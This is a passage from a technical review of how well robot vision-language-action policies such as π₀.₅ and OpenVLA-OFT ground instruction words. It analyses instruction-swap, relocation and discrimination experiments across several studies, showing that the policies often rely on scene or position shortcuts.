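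Averaging over scenes can also hide errors. Scenes A and B from the earlier design each contain a red ball and a blue block, with their sides swapped between the two scenes. Scenes C and D each contain a red block and a blue ball, also swapped. The table gives $p - q$ for each scene, where $p$ and $q$ refer to choices of the red object, whatever its shape.

| How the agent chooses | A | B | C | D | Average |
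|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By colour | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| By shape, with "red" for blocks and "blue" for balls | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| By place, with "red" for left and "blue" for right | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Without regard to the word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents that choose by shape and by place change their choice with every swap, yet they have the same average as an agent that ignores the instruction. So the results should always include a breakdown by scene.

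### Asking four policies for another object

Jiang and colleagues ran the swap in ten simulated scenes from LIBERO-Object with π₀.₅, GR00T N1.7, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The last two are world-action models, which also learn to predict future images. The team also tested π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7 in six real scenes. The requested object was always visible and within reach, and in simulation it had also appeared in the training data. All figures in the table are percentages of trials.

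| Policy and setting | Went for the requested object | Completed the request | Went for the usual target | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, simulation | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π₀.₅, real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
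| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

These results give a rough estimate of $p - q$ if we treat the usual target as the red ball. With the original instruction, the four policies completed between 98.2% and 100% of the LIBERO-Object tasks, so they went for the usual target at least that often. After the swap, they still went for it in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. The difference is therefore about 0.12 to 0.14 for π₀.₅ and at most 0.04 for the others.

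The swap also made π₀.₅ less reliable at the usual task. It completed 98.2% of tasks with the original instruction, but after the swap it completed the usual task in only about 80% of the simulated trials in which it went for the usual target. The new word seems to have disrupted the movement more often than it changed the target. This is evidence that the model processed the word, and Jiang and colleagues' probes support the same conclusion because they recovered the newly named target.

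In a second experiment, they corrupted the instruction with random nouns or replaced it with a random sentence. They scored success on the original task, so a high score means the policy kept doing that task despite the change. The RoboTwin rows use the plain version of the benchmark's scenes.

| Tasks | Instruction | π₀.₅ | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | Original | 98.2% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
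| | Random nouns | 96.6% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| | Random sentence | 64.9% | 52.8% | 87.0% | 49.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | Original | 98.0% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| | Random nouns | 81.5% | 75.2% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
| | Random sentence | 11.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Original | 72.8% | 69.5% | 91.9% | 92.9% |
| | Random nouns | 60.3% | 58.2% | 81.6% | 82.6% |
| | Random sentence | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.0% | 59.6% |

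Replacing the instruction with random sentences nearly eliminated success on LIBERO-Goal, the suite in which the scene doesn't determine the task. On the other suites, the policies often completed the original task without any usable instruction.

LingBot-VA shows why a drop in success under nonsense instructions is a poor measure of instruction following. A random sentence halved its success on LIBERO-Object, so the text clearly affected its behavior. But when the instruction asked for a different object in the same scenes, the model chose that object in only 1.8% of trials.

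The high LIBERO scores with random nouns partly reflect requests that a policy could still follow. The procedure replaced a noun only if it was on a list of 45 common object words. The list includes "basket" but not "milk", "ketchup", "alphabet soup", "orange juice" or "salad dressing", which are five of the ten targets in LIBERO-Object. A request for the milk could therefore become "pick up the milk and place it in the volcano", which still names the right object. The list also omits "stove", so "turn on the stove" in LIBERO-Goal stays intact. The RoboTwin condition is stricter because Jiang and colleagues took the object descriptions from each task's own data and replaced all of them.

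### Touching the requested object

LIBERO-CF contains 50 new tasks in four suites, all with LIBERO's scene layouts. In CF-Spatial (15 tasks), the targets are objects that were only part of the background in training. In CF-Object (10 tasks), the target is a different object from the usual one. CF-Long (10 tasks) has longer tasks with new targets. In CF-OOD (15 tasks), the targets are objects that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

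Fang and colleagues call the rate of contact with an object the grounding rate. They give each policy a "faithful" score for the task in the instruction and a "biased" score for the task that training paired with the scene. The table gives both contact scores as percentages, with the faithful score first.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 6.8 / 84.7 | 70.9 / 37.1 | 39.3 / 61.3 |
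| CF-Object | 2.0 / 99.6 | 6.0 / 59.4 | 11.4 / 68.8 |
| CF-Long | 4.0 / 62.9 | 20.4 / 83.1 | 51.6 / 58.4 |
| CF-OOD | 6.0 / 87.3 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 20.7 / 74.0 |
| Average | 4.7 / 83.6 | 28.8 / 63.0 | 30.8 / 65.6 |

Success rates on the requested task were lower, averaging 0.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, 9.6% for π₀ and 13.2% for π₀.₅. The models completed the scene's training task in 78.6%, 45.0% and 60.9% of trials, respectively.

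The average for π₀ describes none of the suites well. π₀ touched the requested object in most trials on CF-Spatial but in very few on CF-Object. A low faithful score on CF-OOD is weaker evidence of a scene shortcut than a low one on CF-Object, because a policy may fail to recognise an object it never saw during fine-tuning.

Fang and colleagues also plotted where π₀.₅ closed its gripper in 50 trials on CF-Spatial. With the training instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the usual target. With the new instruction, some were around the requested object and others around the usual target. With no instruction, most were around the usual target. The spread under the new instruction suggests that the policy chose based on the word in some trials and on the scene in others. When Fang and colleagues removed the usual target, all three policies touched the requested object more often.

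They also ran the policies on the ordinary LIBERO tasks with no instruction, and the first three rows of the table show the results. The last row repeats the random-sentence condition of Jiang and colleagues for comparison.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, no instruction | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π₀, no instruction | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
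| π₀.₅, no instruction | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π₀.₅, random sentence | 66.4% | 64.9% | 11.7% | 78.6% |

With normal instructions, all three policies succeeded in at least 85% of trials on every suite. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as the model that Lian and colleagues trained without language, so it seems to use nearly all the visual cues to the task in the scenes.

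π₀ lost most of its performance on every suite, including the three in which the scene largely identifies the task. That could look like close attention to language. But on CF-Object, π₀ touched the requested object in only 6.0% of trials and the usual target in 59.4%. A better explanation for much of the loss is that the empty instruction, an unfamiliar input, disrupted its movements.

### How much depends on the task and the training

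*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) varied more than the object named in the instruction. It added 59 new tasks to unchanged LIBERO scenes and ran each one 20 times. π₀.₅ completed 93.8% of trials on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. Its success rate was 29.3% when the new instruction named another object, 31.7% when the new task was to open a drawer instead of moving an object, and 11.0% when a description of position picked out the second of two identical objects. When only the destination changed, for example from the plate to the stove, π₀.₅ failed in all 260 trials.

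The overall success rate of 21.4% gives little idea of what π₀.₅ will do in a particular scene. Success on individual tasks with a new object ranged from 0% to 80%. In the LIBERO-Spatial scenes, the policy completed 3 of 160 trials that asked for a ramekin or cookies instead of the bowl. In the LIBERO-Object scenes, it completed 166 of 440 trials with a new target. The five tasks that described a position produced 11 successes, 9 of them on one task.

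This variation may help explain why studies of the same model disagree. Hou and Zhao found that π₀.₅ succeeded in 37.7% of trials when asked for an unusual target in LIBERO-Object scenes, while Xie and Alanwar found 28% and Jiang and colleagues 11.5%. On CF-Object, Fang and colleagues found 5.8%. The studies chose different alternative objects and may have used different versions of the model, but π₀.₅ failed most trials in all four.

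Hou and Zhao recorded only whether each trial succeeded. They take 0 successes in 260 trials as evidence that π₀.₅ almost completely ignores the destination. That may be right, but the arm could also have headed for the stove and failed to put the object down there. A record of where the arm carried the object would distinguish these explanations.

They also attribute the poor result of π₀-FAST, a variant of π₀, to a heavier reliance on visual patterns. It completed only 2.7% of the new tasks, but only 47.5% of the original ones too, so much of its failure may come from poor movement. A tester therefore needs the original instruction as a baseline, even when studying only the swap.

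*InstructMove* shows that the same kind of policy can respond well to a swap. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π₀.₅ on simulated scenes in which the target was one of several plausible objects, with 100 demonstrations per task. They tested it in 100 scenes with object models it had never seen. With the original instruction, the gripper reached the target in 74% of episodes. When the instruction named another visible object, the gripper reached that object in 72%.

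If the arm approached only one object per episode, it went to the original target in at most 28% of episodes after the swap. In that case $p - q$ is at least 0.46, compared with about 0.13 in the LIBERO-Object scenes of Jiang and colleagues. A likely reason for the difference is that the training scenes in *InstructMove* didn't reveal the target. But the two experiments also used different robots, objects and scoring rules, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

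Even this policy's gripper reached an object in 99% to 100% of episodes when the instruction was empty, said only "object", or named something absent from the scene, and it lifted one in about two thirds. So language could change which object the arm chose, but it mostly didn't control whether the arm would grasp at all. For the invented agent, "pick up the green one" would be a useful sixth condition. If the agent still picks something up, the tester can't treat a confident grasp as a sign that it understood the request.

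The number of candidates in such scenes sets the score expected from chance. *InstructMove* offers six objects when the instruction names a category, three of the same category when it names an attribute such as colour, and two when it describes a position, so picking at random would succeed about 17%, 33% and 50% of the time. π₀.₅ reached the target in 82% of category tasks and 81% of attribute tasks, far above chance. On the position tasks, π₀.₅, GR00T N1.7 and a world-action model called Motus scored between 46% and 51%, which is about chance, so there is no sign that they used the description.

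### A disagreement about π₀.₅

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested several policies with empty instructions and with alterations such as naming the wrong object, adding a negation or changing the request during the episode. Most of their results fit the pattern above. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate stayed at 100% on LIBERO-Object but fell from 100% to 10% on LIBERO-Goal. On LIBERO-Goal, X-VLA also fell from 94% to 10%, and GR00T N1.5 from 97% to 0%.

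Their results for π₀.₅ on LIBERO-Goal contradict each other and, in one table, the other studies.

| Source | Success with the normal instruction | Changed instruction | Success with the changed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 98.0% | None | 10.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 98.0% | Random sentence | 11.7% |
| Grant and colleagues, prompt comparison | 83.3% | Empty | 80.0% |
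| Grant and colleagues, prompt comparison | 83.3% | Wrong object | 76.7% |
| Grant and colleagues, control runs for activation injection | 91.9% | Empty | 0% |
| Grant and colleagues, control runs for cross-task injection | 91.5% | Another task's instruction | 0.0% |

A short calculation shows how surprising the 80% is. Hou and Zhao note that a policy that ignores language can complete at most $1/k$ of the trials when $k$ tasks share a scene. Let $d_i$ be the chance that the policy completes task $i$ without an instruction. If it can complete only one task per episode, the $d_i$ add up to at most 1, and its average success is

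$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks in one scene, so the limit is 10%. The results of 10.2% and 11.7% are close to that limit, and small departures are unsurprising in a finite number of trials. To reach 80%, the policy would have to complete an average of eight tasks per episode, but Grant and colleagues stop episodes after 300 steps, and GR00T N1.5 needed 108 steps on average for a single task. The starting images don't help either, since the classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on first frames did about as well as chance.

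Different checkpoints may explain part of the disagreement between papers. Fang and colleagues used the official LIBERO version of π₀.₅, and Jiang and colleagues used the public code with a version fine-tuned on all of LIBERO. Their scores with normal instructions match to one decimal place on all four suites. The two groups probably used the same model or quoted the same published scores, which makes their agreement on LIBERO-Goal somewhat less independent.

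Grant and colleagues don't name their π₀.₅ checkpoint. It generates 50 actions at a time, while the version Jiang and colleagues analysed generates 10, so the checkpoints probably differ. The appendix also gives a limit of 300 steps, while the main text gives 520. These differences could explain the lower success with normal instructions, but not how a policy could perform the right one of ten tasks without an instruction, or why one paper reports both 80% and 0% for an empty instruction.

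Chance isn't a plausible explanation. The three percentages in the prompt comparison match 25, 24 and 23 successes out of 30. Even with so few episodes, a true rate of 10% would almost never produce 80%.

Grant and colleagues support their claim that π₀.₅ ignores the prompt with a test over 3,396 episodes, which found no significant effect of the type of prompt. Only 380 of those episodes were on LIBERO-Goal. The statistics also don't fit together. The paper reports $F(4, 3391) = 1.23$ and an effect size $\eta^2$ of 0.012, where $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in success that the type of prompt accounts for. But that value of $F$ implies

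$$\eta^2 = \frac{4 \times 1.23}{4 \times 1.23 + 3391} \approx 0.0014.$$

The altered prompts may never have reached the policy in the prompt comparison. Every condition would then repeat the normal one, which is roughly what the table shows. However, a classifier trained on the network's activations identified the type of prompt with 99.3% accuracy, so the prompts must have reached the network at least in the runs that supplied those activations. The results may instead have been mixed up with those from runs in which Grant and colleagues gave an empty prompt but injected activations recorded under the correct one. Those runs succeeded 73% to 77% of the time, but nothing in the paper links them to the prompt comparison.

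The conflict remains unexplained. The limit of about 10%, the two other studies, and Grant and colleagues' own control runs all make it hard to accept 80% as the success rate of π₀.₅ without an instruction. Repeating the comparison while logging the exact text that reached the network and the task the arm carried out in each episode would probably resolve the conflict.

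## Finding which cue the word is tied to

If swapping a word in the instruction changes the agent's choice, the agent is using the word, but it may have tied it to a colour, a shape or a place. Identifying the cue requires a cue-conflict test, in which features that always appeared together in training now belong to different objects or places.

The classic way of separating trained cues comes from an experiment with two pigeons. In *Attention in the Pigeon* (1961), the psychologist George Reynolds rewarded the birds for pecking a key that showed a white triangle on a red background, but not for pecking one that showed a white circle on a green background. Once both birds had learned this, he showed them the colours and the shapes separately. One pigeon pecked mostly at red and the other mostly at the triangle, although their training had been the same.

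Showing a cue alone, as Reynolds did, tests whether that cue is enough to produce a response, while a conflict test shows which cue the agent follows when cues conflict. An agent might respond to colour alone and to shape alone, but still follow colour whenever the two conflict.

In *Understanding Grounded Language Learning Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained agents to follow one-word instructions in a simulated 3D world. Some words were ambiguous because they always went with one shape in one colour. The researchers then split that shape and colour between two objects. Agents tended to choose by shape if their other words all named shapes, and by colour if their other words all named colours. An agent's reading of "red" may therefore depend on the rest of its vocabulary. It can also depend on chance, as in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiments, where agents that differed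 only in their random seed relied on different cues.

For robot arms, most of the recent evidence concerns a third cue, the place where an object stood in training.

### Crossing the instruction with the position

Suppose a robot learned from two kinds of scene. On a green mat, a red cup stood on the left, a blue cup in the middle and a yellow cup on the right, and people always asked for the red one. On a white mat, people always asked for the blue cup, which stood on the right. The tester uses the green mat and tries two instructions with each of two arrangements, the original and one with the red and blue cups swapped. The table shows where the arm goes in each case.

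| How the agent chooses | Original, "red" | Original, "blue" | Exchanged, "red" | Exchanged, "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the cup of the named colour | left | middle | middle | left |
| Goes where the named cup stood in training (instruction shortcut) | left | right | left | right |
| Goes where the usual target stood (scene shortcut to a place) | left | left | left | left |
| Finds the usual target, whatever the word (scene shortcut to an object) | left | left | middle | middle |

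The first column is the training situation, where all four rules agree. Asking for the blue cup in the original arrangement is an ordinary instruction swap. It separates correct binding from both kinds of shortcut because the yellow cup occupies the spot where the blue cup used to stand. If there were only two cups on the mat, the instruction shortcut would not lead to any object.

Asking for the red cup after the exchange is a relocation test. If the arm goes left, it has gone to the red cup's old place, but either the scene or the word could have sent it there. If it goes to the middle, it has found the red cup, but so would a policy that ignores the instruction and always looks for red cups. The fourth combination detects that policy, because the arm would go to the red cup even though the instruction is "blue".

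### Six policies in five scenes

Zhang and colleagues ran the relocation test and the instruction swap on six VLAs: OpenVLA-OFT, π₀, π₀.₅, π₀-FAST, and two that need relatively little computing power, SmolVLA and TurboVLA. The scenes came from LIBERO-Object, in which each task's target stands at one of two fixed positions. For the relocation test, they used LIBERO-PRO, a modified benchmark that exchanges the requested object with another one. For the instruction swap, they kept the original scene and gave the policy the training instruction for a different object in it.

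Only five of the ten scenes were suitable for the swap. In the others, the requested object's training place was also the usual target's place, or the requested object was already at its own training place. In either case, two explanations would make the same prediction.

Each trial was credited to the object or basket nearest to where the gripper first closed. Each policy had 200 episodes per test, except OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA, which had 100.

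In the relocation test, every policy except π₀.₅ did the same thing. These five policies closed the gripper at the requested object's old place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. The swap then divided them:

| Policy | Usual target's place | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
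| SmolVLA | 167 of 200 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π₀ | 0 of 200 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π₀-FAST | 3 of 200 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π₀.₅ | 36 of 200 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA followed a scene shortcut every time, and SmolVLA usually did. The π policies mostly followed an instruction shortcut. The word changed where their arms went, but they almost never closed on the object it named. A tester who checked only for a change would have concluded that they were following the instruction.

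The table may also overstate how well these policies distinguish individual words. The ten named objects stood in only two places during training, so a policy could send the arm to the named object's old place just by sorting the names into two groups. If the milk and ketchup had stood in the same place, a policy that treated "milk" and "ketchup" as the same word would produce the same counts as one that distinguished them.

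π₀.₅ was the only policy that reached moved objects in the relocation test. It closed on the requested object in 42 of 200 episodes, at the object's old place in 121, and elsewhere in 37. Without the 14 in which the object stood at the other training place, 28 remain. (The 29 that Zhang and colleagues use in their later experiments comes from a rerun, in which the arm closed on the object 43 times.)

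The scene shortcut to an object could also explain these successes. π₀.₅ might sometimes look for the scene's usual target without using the word, which would count as a success in a relocation test. During the swap, it went to the usual target in 36 of 200 episodes, which is close to 42. Combining the relocation with a new request, as in the last column of the cup example, would test this explanation directly. The successes disappeared when Zhang and colleagues blocked the image tokens from receiving information from the instruction, which is evidence against the shortcut.

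The rate varies widely between objects. In a larger run of 50 episodes for each of the ten targets, π₀.₅ reached the moved cream cheese every time, the butter in 50% of episodes, the alphabet soup in 42% and the orange juice in 28%. It never reached the other six. A diagnosis for "butter" may therefore be wrong for "ketchup", even in the same network.

### How far to move the object

Moving an object only a short distance can make an instruction shortcut look like correct binding. Zhang and colleagues moved each of three LIBERO-Goal objects to six new places and left its old place empty. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the moved object, based on 40 episodes per policy in each of the first two rows and 100 in the last.

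| Distance moved | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | π₀-FAST | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 5.0% | 42.5% | 80.0% | 100.0% |
| 20 to 30 cm | 2.5% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Over 30 cm | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 24.0% |

π₀-FAST looks competent after short moves, but it almost never found an object more than 30 cm from its old place. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruction brings the arm to a familiar place and that vision then corrects the last part of the movement. If so, an arm that arrives near the object can find it without having located it from its name.

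After a long move, by contrast, the arm may miss an object because it can't work in that part of the table. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this in another experiment by placing each of the ten LIBERO-Object targets at the same new spot, about 11 cm from one of the two training places and 32 cm from the other. π₀.₅ closed on the target in all 50 episodes with the five objects from the nearer place, but in none of the 50 with the five from the farther place. The arm could plainly reach the spot, so the failures must have had another cause.

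This control is easy to copy. If the arm fails to fetch a moved object, the tester can take an object that usually stands near the new spot, put it there, and ask the arm to fetch it.

### Could the earlier swap separate the two shortcuts?

Zhang and colleagues report that after a swap, π₀.₅ usually goes to the place where the requested object stood in training. Jiang and colleagues also tested π₀.₅ in LIBERO-Object scenes, where it went for the usual target 86.5% of the time. These results would be compatible if, in most cases, the usual target stood in the requested object's training place, because both shortcuts would then lead to the usual target.

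The distances that Zhang and colleagues report imply that alphabet soup, ketchup, butter, milk and chocolate pudding shared one training place, and that cream cheese, salad dressing, barbecue sauce, tomato sauce and orange juice shared the other. This grouping also explains why they left five scenes out of their swap. In four of them, the usual target and the new one belong to the same group. In the fifth, a request for soup in the cream cheese scene, the soup presumably already stood at its own training place.

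Jiang and colleagues list five alternative targets for each of their ten scenes, which makes 50 combinations of scene and request. In every scene, two alternatives belong to the usual target's group and three belong to the other. The training places therefore coincide in 20 of the 50 combinations, so their swap could separate the shortcuts only in the other 30.

Assume that each combination had the same number of trials, and that π₀.₅ behaved as it did for Zhang and colleagues. It would have gone to the usual target's place in 96.5% of the trials where the training places coincide, since both shortcuts lead there, and in 18% of the rest. The expected overall share is

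$$0.4 \times 0.965 + 0.6 \times 0.18 \approx 0.49.$$

That is far below 86.5%. Even if every trial with coinciding places ended at the usual target, the arm must have gone there in at least

$$\frac{0.865 - 0.4}{0.6} \approx 78\%$$

of the other trials, compared with 18% for Zhang and colleagues. Overlapping places can explain some of the difference between the papers, but most of it remains.

The scoring rules don't explain the rest. Jiang and colleagues counted committed approaches, which leaves some room for judgement, but they also checked whether the usual target ended up in the basket. It did in 69.5% of all trials. By the same calculation, π₀.₅ must have completed the usual task in at least 49% of the trials in which the training places differed. It would rarely have done that if the arm had gone to the other training place.

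The wording of the instructions doesn't explain the discrepancy either, because both groups used the sentence pattern from training. A difference in checkpoints might explain it, although both groups may have used the same one. The groups also chose different scenes, and five combinations may not be typical of 50. All five new requests that LIBERO-PRO assigns to these scenes appear in Jiang and colleagues' list, so running those five with one checkpoint and both scoring rules would narrow down the cause.

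A third result looks more like an instruction shortcut. When Xie and Alanwar swapped instructions in LIBERO-Object scenes, π₀.₅ completed neither the scene's own task nor the requested one in 42% of episodes. Many of these failures could occur because the arm went to the other training place, where there will often be a third object. But dropping the right object would also count as completing neither task, and their measure doesn't distinguish the two. In Jiang and colleagues' trials, only about 0.5% of choices were for something other than the usual target or the requested object.

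With LIBERO-PRO's new requests in all ten LIBERO-Object scenes, π₀.₅ first closed on the requested object in 13.0% of 500 episodes. In the swap by Jiang and colleagues, it also went for the requested object in 13.0% of trials. Success rates alone would not show that the two studies disagree about what it did the rest of the time.

Even those correct choices are doubtful evidence of correct binding. Of the 65 in the LIBERO-PRO run, 50 came from the request for soup in the cream cheese scene. π₀ and π₀-FAST also closed on the soup in all 50 of their episodes there, and never on the requested object in the other nine scenes. If the soup was where it had been in training, a policy could reach it by going to a memorized location. Before running a swap, a tester should list where each object was in training and mark the combinations in which a shortcut would produce the correct choice.

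### Keeping the instruction and changing the image

*LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reversed the swap by keeping the instruction fixed and changing the image. Its instructions named directions, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. Directions make the results easier to interpret than object names would, because a robot told to move left should do so whatever the camera shows. If it were told to fetch the red ball, it would have to look for the ball, so its movement should change with the image.

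The policy combined a pretrained image-and-text model, InternVL3-1B, with a component that generates continuous movements. Lin and colleagues trained it on images paired with instructions, as is usual for a VLA, but only on short movements in a given direction. They then tested it on four kinds of image, with 100 cases of each.

| Image given with the instruction | Moved to the commanded side | Average cosine | Separation ratio |
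|---|---|---|---|
| The image paired with it | 98% | 0.95 | 2.35 |
| No image | 63% | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| Another image of the same scene | 66% | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| An image from a movement the opposite way | 35% | 0.03 | 1.03 |

Moving at random would put the arm on the commanded side half the time. The cosine compares the direction of the movement with that of the demonstrated one, and runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite. The separation ratio is the average distance between movements made under different instructions divided by the average distance between movements made under the same instruction. A ratio near 1 means changing the instruction made almost no difference to the movement.

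The policy appears to follow the words almost perfectly when it has its usual image. Without that image, opposite instructions produced nearly indistinguishable movements. Lin and colleagues conclude that ordinary VLA training doesn't reliably tie movement to language, and the evidence is strong for this policy. It was trained on short movements named by their direction, which would seem to favour learning the words.

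The last row is weaker evidence that the image controlled the arm's movement. A policy that followed the opposite image would have moved to the commanded side in about 2% of cases, with a cosine near −0.95. The arm moved to the wrong side in 65% of cases, but the average cosine was about zero. Either something still pulled it toward the commanded side, or the mismatched input made its movements erratic.

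The robot's posture, rather than the words, may have led the policy to move to the commanded side. Lin and colleagues also kept the reported posture fixed, and posture can be a clue to the direction of movement. For example, an arm already close to the table is more likely to have moved up than down in training. This could explain why the policy still moved to the commanded side in 63% of cases without an image, even though the separation ratio suggests the words had very little effect. The fixed posture also means that a substituted image may show the arm in a different position from the one the sensors report, which adds a second conflict to the intended one.

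The tester could separate these influences by giving both "up" and "down" from each posture, with no image, and checking whether the direction of movement changed. If it didn't, the 63% would reflect posture or a habitual movement.

A tester can't use direction words to detect misbinding to an object, because "left" doesn't name one. To test object names, the tester has to change the image but keep a correct answer available. Swapping the two cups works because the new image still contains the requested cup and the word still determines which cup is right.

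## Testing whether the agent can tell the target from its rival

Choice data can't distinguish between two versions of the invented agent, one that can't see colour and one that sees colour but takes "red" to mean "block". Even when the choice is between a red ball and a blue ball, neither agent has a block to fetch, so each takes a ball without regard to the word. More scenes of this kind won't help, because both agents choose by shape and follow the same rule.

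A discrimination test looks for some other response that depends on colour, even an incorrect one. Suppose the agent takes the blue ball in 45 of 50 trials regardless of the instruction, even though the balls change sides between trials. It must be detecting some difference between them, perhaps because it saw blue balls in training but never a red one.

If the agent reliably responds differently to the two objects, it can tell them apart. The lack of a difference is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the agent may see both colours and have no reason to act on them. The difference also has to come from colour. Red and blue objects usually differ in brightness, so even an agent with greyscale vision might sort the balls. Using several shades of each colour, with some reds brighter than some blues, prevents the agent from relying on brightness.

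### Removing the usual target

The simplest change is to remove the object that the policy keeps choosing. Fang and colleagues did this in the CF-Spatial scenes without changing the instructions. Averaged over three policies, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% of trials, and success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. Many of the earlier failures therefore can't have come from an inability to handle the requested object.

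The contact rates need a correction, because a lucky choice is more likely when there are fewer objects. Let $p$ be the contact rate before the removal and $m$ the number of objects left that the arm might take. Assume that trials which already ended at the requested object still do, and that in all the others the arm now takes one of the $m$ objects at random. The expected contact rate is then

$$p + \frac{1-p}{m}.$$

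The right value of $m$ depends on what each scene contains, so the table tries three values. All figures are percentages of trials.

| Policy | Before removal | Expected, $m=4$ | Expected, $m=3$ | Expected, $m=2$ | Observed after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 | 30.1 | 37.9 | 53.4 | 31.9 |
| π₀ | 70.9 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 85.5 | 92.7 |
| π₀.₅ | 39.3 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
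| Average | 39.0 | 54.3 | 59.3 | 69.5 | 64.4 |

With three objects left, random choice would account for about 20 of the 25 points that the policies gained on average. Only π₀ beats the expected rate under all three assumptions. OpenVLA-OFT gained roughly as much as an arm that ignored the word would.

This correction may be too severe, because it assumes that the arm always touches something. An arm that returned to the empty spot where the usual target had been would touch nothing, and OpenVLA-OFT did go to remembered places in the relocation tests. It would be better to measure the baseline by running the reduced scene with an empty instruction, or with a request for one of the other remaining objects, and counting how often the arm reaches the same object anyway.

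Removing an object also makes the scene look less like the training scenes, and that alone could weaken a scene shortcut. Removing a bystander instead would show how large that effect is. Another option is to replace the usual target with an unfamiliar object of similar size, which keeps the number of candidates the same.

Even with these controls, the removal test can't show that the policy distinguishes the requested object from the usual target, because the usual target is gone. If the tester removes the blue block and leaves only the red ball on the table, the invented agent will probably pick up the ball whether or not it sees colour. The test is more useful as evidence that the usual target was attracting the arm.

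### Two objects that training did not favour

Leaving two candidates on the table gives the agent a choice again. Neither should be the usual target, so that habit doesn't favour one of them. The tester then switches the instruction between the two objects. If the arm goes to the named object each time, the policy can tell them apart and has usable links for the words. To test colour, the objects should have the same shape, such as a red cup and a blue cup.

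Fang and colleagues ran real-robot trials close to this design, but they kept the usual target in the scene. They fine-tuned π₀.₅ on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each of two alternatives. They then gave each instruction ten times, varying the objects' positions. The table shows which object the arm went for when the instruction named an alternative.

| Scene (usual target first) | Requested | Usual target | Requested object | Other alternative |
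|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta | Sprite | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | Fanta | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Tape, mustard, Pringles | Mustard | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| | Pringles | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| White cups in the middle, on the left, on the right | Left cup | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| | Right cup | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Corn cans on the table, on a plate, in a bowl | Can on the plate | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| | Can in the bowl | 0 | 5 | 5 |

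The three drink cans have the same shape, and the arm reached for the correct one in 19 of 20 trials. π₀.₅ can therefore distinguish them by their surface alone.

In the cup trials, the arm went to the middle cup on 15 of 20 requests. On the other five it went to the correct side every time, which guessing between left and right would achieve only about 3% of the time. The policy may therefore be able to tell left from right but have a strong habit of taking the middle cup. Five trials are weak evidence, and a scene with only the left and right cups would test this properly.

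With the corn cans, however, habit wasn't the problem, because the arm never took the usual can. It took the can on the plate in 8 of 10 trials when asked for that can, and still took the plate can in 5 of 10 when asked for the one in the bowl. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, so these trials are poor evidence that the policy told the two cans apart.

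A failure in the two-object test can also mean that the policy sees both objects but hasn't learned what to call them. Both versions of the invented agent would ignore the word when choosing between a red cup and a blue cup. Unless the agent happens to prefer one colour, telling the versions apart requires a response that doesn't depend on the word "red".

### Asking a question instead

A question can elicit that response if it leaves out the suspect word. An agent that takes "red" to mean "block" may answer "Which one is red?" with "the block", which only repeats the error. "Are these two balls the same colour?" requires only a comparison. The tester should show matching and non-matching pairs equally often, since an agent that always answers "no" would otherwise seem to see colour. Asking the same question with a blank image shows how often the agent can guess the answer from the text.

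Many robot policies can't answer questions reliably, because they were trained to respond to text with movements. If such a network gives a wrong or meaningless answer, it may have lost the ability to answer but still be able to see. A correct answer shows that the network has the information, though it may not use that information when it moves.

An easier option is to question the pretrained image-and-text model the policy was built from. A correct answer from this backbone shows that the picture contains enough detail and that a network of this design can use it. The policy may still have lost the distinction, because robot training changes the weights to predict movements more accurately and does nothing to preserve distinctions that the demonstrations never required.

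### What robot training does to the backbone

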